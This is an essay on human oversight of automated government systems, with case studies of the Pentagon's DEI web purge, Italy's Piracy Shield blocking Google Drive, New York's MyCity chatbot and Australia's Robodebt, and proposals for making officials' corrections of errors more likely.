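Templates also help in English. In 2021, FEMA hired a team at the University at Albany to build the Message Design Dashboard, whose prompts help officials write alerts faster and include the information that makes people act sooner, according to the Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin's *Local officials have a powerful tool to warn residents of emergencies* (2025). An AI tool could fill in a similar form and show the river reading beside the sentence that uses it, so the official would have only a few facts to check.

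### Matching the control to the time available

An agency can choose its controls by asking how soon the harm would occur and whether it could undo a mistake.

| Time available | Example | Check before release | Control afterwards | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds | Earthquake alert | Software only, with people maintaining the sensors beforehand | Correction on the same channel | Send the alert |
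| Minutes | Flash flood or local tsunami | Two officers in the same room, with a short limit | Cancellation and correction together | Send the alert |
| Hours | Distant tsunami or river forecast | Careful reading and calls to local officials | Cancellation and correction together | Call others, then send before a fixed deadline |
| Days or longer | Removal of an old web page | Full review by two people | Restoration from a saved copy | Leave the page up |
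| Seconds per answer, all day | Chatbot | Tests before each update and automatic checks on answers | Stop or rollback, then a notice to affected users | Show links to official pages |

A single system may belong in more than one row, as Washington's sirens do. Its software could limit checking to a share of the time left before the danger arrives. At 5%, officers would have about ten minutes to read a bulletin about a tsunami from Alaska and 30 to 60 seconds for one from the Cascadia zone. The same rule would allow about a third of a second for Carson City.

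## Do officials use the power they have?

An official can have the authority, knowledge and time to correct a mistake and still leave it alone. Whether she acts depends partly on what will happen to her afterwards.

Suppose Marta thinks there is a chance q that a drafted removal order is wrong. Her employer penalises her by K if she rejects an order that was right, and by S if she signs one that was wrong. To protect herself, she should reject the order only when

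q × S > (1 − q) × K

To minimize her expected penalty, an official should reject a removal order when q > K ÷ (K + S), where q is the probability that the order is wrong, K is her penalty for rejecting a correct order, and S is her penalty for signing a wrong one. If her employer treats both mistakes alike, she should reject any order that is more likely wrong than right. But if the penalty for leaving up a fake advertisement is nine times the penalty for removing a lawful page, she should sign unless she is more than 90% sure that the order is wrong. Training might help her estimate q, but it would not change that threshold. Few officials make this calculation, and some follow their conscience whatever the penalty, but penalties and deadlines still influence whether officials sign or reject orders.

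### The Pentagon's one-week deadline

On February 26, 2025, the Pentagon's public affairs office ordered the whole department to remove material promoting diversity, equity and inclusion from its websites and social media. The memo, *Digital Content Refresh* (2025), cited President Trump's executive orders, set a deadline of March 5, and required staff to archive whatever they removed.

The memo also required any office that could not sort its social media by the deadline to hide every news article, photo and video from the four years of the Biden presidency until someone had reviewed them all. Staff who read carefully therefore risked having to hide far more than staff who deleted quickly. Offices could request an exception or more time, but only before noon on March 5, according to FEDweek's *Pentagon Orders Removal of DEI Content from Digital Channels* (2025).

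Much of the Pentagon's work to remove web content was automated. Officials quoted in the Associated Press' *The Pentagon's DEI purge* described a program that searched for dozens of words, including "gay", "bias" and "female", and added "DEI" to the web address of any page containing one, which marked the page for removal. Bertrand, Britzky and Liebermann's *Massive purge of Pentagon websites includes content on Holocaust remembrance* describes a database of more than 24,000 articles that the department had removed or flagged across more than 1,000 websites, including a profile of a Holocaust survivor and advice on preventing breast cancer and suicide. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon DEI removal efforts marred by ‘incorrectly’ flagged content* reports that several photos of a dredging project in California were also flagged, probably because an engineer's surname was Gay.

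The search program did not work as well on social media, so staff went through those posts by hand, at night and on weekends. They were often unsure what the rules covered, and they deleted posts when in doubt. Officials told the Associated Press that senior military leaders could lose their jobs if anyone found a stray post celebrating diversity. In the formula, K was very large and S was close to zero.

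An official quoted in the American Homefront Project's *The Pentagon's DEI purge continues to spark confusion* also feared retaliation for not going far enough. The official wondered whether some colleagues were deleting too much on purpose, so that the damage would force leaders to retreat.

Nobody read the 24,000 flagged articles first, and their number does not explain why. At five minutes each, reading them would take 2,000 hours, or one working week for 50 people, and the Pentagon employs hundreds of thousands of civilians. Reviewers would also have needed a clear rule and permission to keep a page, but the officials who spoke to reporters said they had neither.

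### Denial, then restoration

The Pentagon at first denied that it was removing images of the Enola Gay, the aircraft that dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima. On March 7, its "Rapid Response" account called the claim "fake news." Over the next two weeks, outsiders kept finding missing pages. Native American tribes condemned the removal of material on the Navajo Code Talkers, who used their language to send secret messages in the Second World War, and the department restored some of it days later. It also restored a page about the baseball player Jackie Robinson after a public outcry.

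On March 20, the chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, acknowledged in a video that the department had taken down some important content by mistake and promised to restore it quickly. A keyword had been enough to remove a page, but staff were reluctant to put anything back without approval from senior leaders. They were also still waiting to hear whether stories about military "firsts", such as the first woman to fly a fighter jet, counted as history.

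Officials also warned that most of the deleted images were permanently lost. But the memo had required staff to keep copies, so the main obstacle may have been permission to republish the images rather than missing files. One senior official lost his position. Fox News, citing the Washington Post, reported that the department moved John Ullyot, the press secretary, to other work after he answered reporters' questions about the Robinson page with a statement attacking DEI. The reason was apparently that statement, and staff still had the same incentive to delete when in doubt.

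### Did software or staff choose the pages?

Parnell attributed the mistakes to "the realities of AI tools and other software", but a Defense Department official told Fox News that staff had flagged the Robinson page by mistake and that software later removed everything they had marked. The official said managers had instructed a group of employees on February 27 to flag DEI pages, and gave them about a week to examine thousands of documents with little supervision.

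The officials who spoke to the Associated Press said a program did much of the flagging as well. Bertrand and colleagues likewise cited an internal email and three officials who described an automated script run by the department's web administrators. These accounts could all be true, but of different websites. A keyword search seems to have flagged the dredging photos, because a person looking at them would have had no reason to think of diversity. The Robinson page is harder to judge, since staff also had instructions to remove stories about the first member of a group to achieve something.

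None of this required AI in the usual sense. Any word processor can search for the word "gay", though some officials called the search an AI command. Parnell's explanation also drew attention away from decisions people had made, since his own office had issued the memo that set the deadline and the penalty for lateness.

People had reviewed the social media posts one by one, and they also deleted too much. One official told Bertrand and colleagues that the department now saw the need for a "more deliberative process involving human beings", but adding a reviewer to the website search would have helped only if she could keep a doubtful page without endangering her boss.

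### Thirty minutes to block

Piracy Shield, Italy's system for blocking illegal broadcasts, puts similar pressure on private companies. Italy's communications regulator, AGCOM, has operated it since February 2024, mainly to stop pirate streams of live football. It is an automated reporting platform and does not depend on AI. A block goes through four steps:

1. A rights holder, such as the sports streaming company DAZN, obtains an initial order from AGCOM to protect its broadcasts.
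2. When it finds further pirate streams, it reports their domain names or IP addresses through the platform and uploads evidence.
3. The platform automatically checks that the report is complete and that the address is not on a list of protected sites.
4. Internet providers receive the address and must block it within 30 minutes.

Unless someone complains, AGCOM does not consider whether a particular block is justified. It explained this procedure in a reply to EU officials that appears in the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission* (2025).

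At 6:56 p.m. on October 19, 2024, DAZN reported a domain name and an IP address that belonged to Google. The platform accepted them, and providers blocked Google Drive, which millions of Italians use to store files. Access had almost completely failed by about 9 p.m., according to TorrentFreak's *Google Drive Blackout in Italy After Another Major Anti-Piracy Blunder*. The domain name identified Google and the product, so anyone who read it should have seen the mistake.

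AGCOM's *Delibera n. 400/24/CONS* (2024), a formal warning to DAZN, records that DAZN withdrew its reports at 12:17 and 12:20 a.m. The withdrawal came 5 hours and 21 minutes after the report. Providers then began to lift the blocks, but TorrentFreak estimated that about 20% of Italians still could not reach their files twelve hours after the block began, because some providers had not yet unblocked the IP address.

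### Who could have unblocked Google Drive?

DAZN had the quickest official remedy, because the platform lets a rights holder cancel its own report within 24 hours. Google could have complained to AGCOM, but the regulator has ten days to decide. AGCOM's board could have stopped the whole platform. One of its five commissioners, Elisa Giomi, proposed an immediate suspension after the block, but the majority voted against it, according to TorrentFreak's *Piracy Shield Crisis Erupts as AGCOM Board Member Slams Huge Toll*.

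The providers could technically restore access within minutes, but they had good reason not to. CCIA Europe's *Concerns regarding proposed amendments to the Italian Piracy Shield platform* (2025) argues that 30 minutes gives a provider no practical chance to verify an order. CCIA represents large technology companies, which have an interest in weaker blocking rules, but a small provider with no engineer on duty on a Saturday night would struggle to check an order in that time.

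A provider that delays also takes a legal risk. Under AGCOM's *Modifiche al regolamento in materia di tutela del diritto d'autore* (2025), which amended the rules that July, a provider that ignores a block and files no complaint faces penalties, and AGCOM notifies the police. The block stays in force while a complaint is pending. TorrentFreak's *Google Victim Blamed For Piracy Shield Blunder, Warning Over Infiltration Risk* (2024) explains that under a separate law, passed weeks before the Google Drive block, providers can face prison if they fail to report suspected piracy. Slides from a talk at the IETF, the body that develops internet standards, put the maximum sentence at one year.

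DAZN risked much less by making the false report. AGCOM found that DAZN's evidence showed neither a current violation nor that the addresses served only illegal purposes. It warned the company not to do it again but imposed no fine. Providers that blocked Google Drive were obeying the rules, and any that refused would have had to rely on AGCOM agreeing with them later.

The largest penalty so far went to Cloudflare, an American company that carries and protects traffic for many websites. AGCOM fined it more than €14 million for refusing to block addresses reported through the platform. Giomi voted against the fine, according to Il Sole 24 Ore (2026). Cloudflare rejected the order as a whole, so the case does not show how AGCOM would treat a provider that delayed one obviously mistaken block. But a fine of that size gives other companies a reason not to risk such a delay.

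### The regulator's defence

AGCOM argues for speed mainly because a live match loses most of its value once it ends. Its reply to the European Commission cites the European Parliament's view, set out in a resolution, that illegal sports streams do the most harm in their first 30 minutes online. AGCOM also points to the protected list, the evidence that rights holders must upload, the right to complain, and a public search tool that shows whether an IP address is blocked.

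Massimiliano Capitanio, another AGCOM commissioner, called the Google Drive block serious but attributed it to an erroneous report. He noted that the platform had disabled 600 domains and 200 IP addresses on the same day without problems. He argued that Google could have avoided the block by registering its addresses for the protected list. Registration might have prevented the Google Drive block, but small shop owners are unlikely to know that the list exists or that their websites share an address with a pirate stream.

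The urgency of a live match also doesn't explain why a block should last after the match ends. An early draft of the rules would have ended each block when the event ended. AGCOM dropped that limit after most respondents to a public consultation objected, partly because temporary blocks would be harder to manage. AGCOM can now order providers to unblock addresses after six months, mainly when their blocking systems are nearly full.

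*90th Minute*, by Raffaele Sommese, Anna Sperotto and colleagues, was the first study of the damage to lawful sites. APNIC's summary, *An Italian case study* (2025), reports that blocks affected hundreds of legitimate services, often because they shared an IP address with a pirate stream. In *Yildirim v. Turkey*, too, an order against one site cut off others that had done nothing wrong. A study cited in Vitale's *Piracy Shield, la commissaria AGCOM smonta i numeri* (2026) found 510 legitimate sites that had been blocked for an average of 320 days. Millions of people noticed the loss of Google Drive within hours, but the owner of a little-known site may have seen only a fall in Italian visitors.

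TorrentFreak describes a conference talk in which the network engineer Massimiliano Stucchi reported that the platform had blocked the address of a provider's own warning page. Anyone sent to that page would have been unable to read why a site was unavailable or how to complain.

AGCOM has since tightened some rules and loosened others. Since July 2025, it can suspend a careless rights holder's access to the platform, and rights holders must not report addresses if blocking them has a high risk of affecting lawful sites. People outside the process now have ten days from learning of a defect to complain, which helps owners who discover a block late. But rights holders, who previously had to declare that an address served only illegal purposes, now need to declare that it serves mainly illegal purposes.

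Piracy Shield was still growing in 2026. Zazoom's *Piracy Shield come è cambiata la lotta alla pirateria online in Italia* (2026) counted more than 121,000 blocked domains and 20,000 IP addresses in October. Pekic's *Italy* (2026) reports a survey for the Italian anti-piracy federation FAPAV in which 70% of adults considered tools such as Piracy Shield effective and piracy had fallen by 4% since 2024. The survey cannot show how much of that fall blocking caused, since people had also become more aware of fines.

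In a 2025 letter, the European Commission praised Italy's aim but questioned whether the system complied with the Digital Services Act and respected freedom of expression, according to *EU raises concerns over Italy's anti-piracy system* (Pekic, 2025). Italian judges have mostly supported AGCOM. Cloudflare's *Standing up for the open Internet* reports, though, that a court ordered the regulator in December 2025 to give Cloudflare the records behind its blocking orders. But in July 2026, the administrative court for Lazio upheld the fine. It rejected Cloudflare's arguments, including that AGCOM had not checked whether the reports were reliable, according to Punto Informatico's *Prima vittoria di AGCOM*. Cloudflare said it would appeal to Italy's highest administrative court.

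### New York's chatbot stays online

Officials could switch off New York City's MyCity chatbot without canceling an order or risking a fine. Mayor Eric Adams's administration launched it in October 2023 to help business owners understand city rules. It ran on Microsoft's AI service and, unlike Piracy Shield, used a large language model.

In March 2024, Colin Lecher of The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, reported in *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* that New York City's chatbot had told users that employers could take a share of their workers' tips, landlords could refuse tenants who pay with housing vouchers, and shops could refuse cash. All three are illegal in New York.

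Adams admitted that some answers were wrong but kept the chatbot running. He argued that the city could fix a new technology only by using it in real conditions, and he mocked people who would abandon it at the first problem. The city strengthened its warnings and told users not to treat the answers as legal advice, but reporters were still getting false answers days later. The chatbot was meant to explain the law to people who did not know it, so users who followed the warning to check every answer had to do much of the work it was supposed to save them.

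People using the city's chatbot had little reason to complain. An employer wrongly told that he may keep part of his staff's tips would welcome the answer, and a waiter who lost the money would never see it. The mayor had presented the chatbot as an example of modern government, so switching it off would have been a public admission of failure, while the harm from leaving it on fell largely on workers and tenants.

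The chatbot outlasted the administration that launched it. In January 2026, 22 months after Lecher's report, the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and said he would end it to save money. Because Mamdani had not launched the chatbot, he could admit that it had failed without taking the blame, and he could count the closure as a saving in a difficult budget.

### Robodebt and the warnings that stopped nothing

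Robodebt, an Australian scheme that dealt with benefits rather than public information, left an unusually full record of what happens when people warn of a problem and nobody with enough power responds. A royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, reported on it in July 2023.

The software took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Her annual income was A$26,000, so the software calculated that she had earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which she earned nothing. Unless she could prove otherwise, the department demanded some of her benefits back.

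In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging did not fit the law, which based benefits on what a person had actually earned in each fortnight. The 2015 cabinet proposal nevertheless said that the scheme needed no new legislation. The government expected the scheme to save more than A$1 billion, so anyone who stopped it would have had to explain a budget shortfall.

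Staff objected as well. Colleen Taylor, who worked on benefit compliance, wrote to the head of her department in early 2017 that the scheme was raising debts people did not owe, but the scheme continued. That March, Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that the department could not prove a debt by averaging alone, and he reached the same conclusion in several later cases.

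These rulings cancelled individual debts but left the department that ran the software to decide whether to stop it. Decisions at that level of the tribunal did not bind the department in other cases, and the tribunal did not normally publish them. The department could have appealed to a higher level, where a public ruling might have settled the question for everyone, but it did not appeal and kept sending notices based on the same method.

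Other warnings also had no effect. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, examined the scheme in 2017, but the royal commission found that the two departments involved had misled his office. In 2018, an outside law firm drafted advice that averaging had no proper legal basis. The Department of Social Services never asked the firm to finalise the advice.

The government stopped relying solely on averaging in November 2019. By then, two women had challenged their debts in the Federal Court with help from Victoria Legal Aid. The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser in court, had also concluded that the method was unlawful. Later that month, the court declared one of the women's debts invalid, with the government's consent. In 2020, the government promised to repay about A$721 million.

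Some Robodebt officials received legal warnings about the scheme. They could leave a draft unfinished or decline to appeal, and the scheme would continue without anyone having to sign a decision to continue it.

### Who raised the alarm, and who acted

| Case | What the system was | Who raised the alarm | Who finally acted | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon web removals | Keyword search and script, plus staff | Journalists, tribes, lawmakers and other members of the public | Pentagon leaders, who restored some pages | About two weeks from the first denial to an admission |
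| Google Drive block | Automated reporting platform | Users and network engineers | DAZN, then internet providers | Over five hours to withdraw the reports; more than twelve to restore access everywhere |
| MyCity | Chatbot using a large language model | Journalists | A new mayor | 22 months |
| Robodebt | Data matching and income averaging | Government lawyers, staff, claimants and tribunal members | The government, facing a court case it expected to lose | Almost five years from the first legal advice |

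In all four cases, somebody had the authority to correct the error well before anyone did. How long the correction took depended more on whether the people in charge would suffer if they left the fault alone than on the type of software. The longest delay involved the simplest arithmetic. The loss of Google Drive embarrassed DAZN and AGCOM the same evening, whereas Robodebt's victims had to argue their cases separately.

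These cases became famous because officials failed to act, so they cannot show how often officials fail. A web editor who saved a page, or an engineer who persuaded a rights holder to withdraw a report within ten minutes, would probably not have made the news.

### Protecting people who override

Many laws protect officials who refuse to break the law, but a lawful order can still produce absurd results. A Pentagon web editor who kept the page about the Holocaust survivor would have needed a different protection, an assurance that nobody would punish her for a reasonable judgment made in good faith and recorded at the time. The memo could have provided this assurance by letting staff leave doubtful pages up until a second person had read them.

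Internet providers could have similar protection. If a reported address appeared to belong to a major service that many unrelated people use, a provider could delay the block for up to an hour, provided it told AGCOM immediately. A general right to delay would defeat the purpose of blocking, since an hour is most of a football match, and some providers might use it to avoid blocking altogether. AGCOM could therefore limit the right to these shared services and withdraw it from providers that abuse it.

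Protection would not have been enough in Robodebt, where several people spoke up and nobody responded. There, the law could have required a response. For example, if a tribunal rules that an automated system lacks a legal basis, the agency could have 28 days to appeal publicly, ask parliament to change the law, or stop using the system. With that deadline, Carney's first ruling would have forced a decision by early April 2017. The agency could keep the system running during an appeal, because one mistaken tribunal member should not be able to shut down a national programme.

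### Making approval as demanding as rejection

Reviewers correct fewer errors when correcting takes more work than accepting the AI's decision. An agency can also equalise the effort by requiring a one-sentence explanation for either choice. Under this rule, Pentagon staff would have had to explain why a page on breast cancer promoted DEI, and some would probably have noticed the mistake.

Officials might paste the same sentence every time. An agency could reduce this by asking for a specific fact, such as the passage that breaks the rule, and by checking a sample of the answers. The extra work would still slow down correct removals. At 30 seconds each, 2,000 orders a day would add nearly 17 hours of work, so Marta's regulator might limit the requirement to news sites, charities and other pages where a mistake would do the most harm.

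Requiring the same paperwork to keep a page as to remove it also leaves the penalties unequal. An official who fears being fired for keeping a page will write whatever justification lets her remove it. To change this, her managers would have to count wrongful removals against the office as seriously as missed ones, which is difficult when their own superiors care only about missed ones.

### Publishing override rates and removals

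Published override rates could reveal an office where officials never reject an order. If Marta's team signed all 50,000 orders it received in a month, journalists could ask whether the classifier had really made no mistakes. But a director who wanted to look careful could tell staff to reject one order in fifty, so the agency should also publish how often staff catch errors planted to test them.

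AGCOM could publish how many Piracy Shield reports each rights holder withdrew, how many complaints succeeded and how long providers took to lift a block. A company that repeatedly reported shared addresses would then be easy to spot before its reports blocked another service as large as Google Drive.

A public log of removals would help with errors that no reviewer notices. The Pentagon's memo called for a "blanket statement" on social media that content had been removed, which gave readers no information about any particular post. A useful log would list each page's title, the date, the reason and the office responsible, with a link to the archived copy where the law allowed. With such a log, the tribes would not have had to discover for themselves that content about the Code Talkers had been removed, and a historian could have searched for other mistakes.

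Italy's search tool is only a partial substitute, because users have to know which address to look up. One complaint in the slides from the IETF talk is that there is no public list of everything the platform has blocked. AGCOM could object that a complete public list would help people find pirate streams. To avoid that, it could give the full list to independent researchers, publish only the entries that affect shared addresses, and automatically notify the owners of other sites on those addresses. APNIC also recommends blocking domain names before IP addresses, setting time limits on blocks and making them easier to lift. Time limits would help even site owners who never learn about the log, because their sites would come back without anyone having to admit a mistake.
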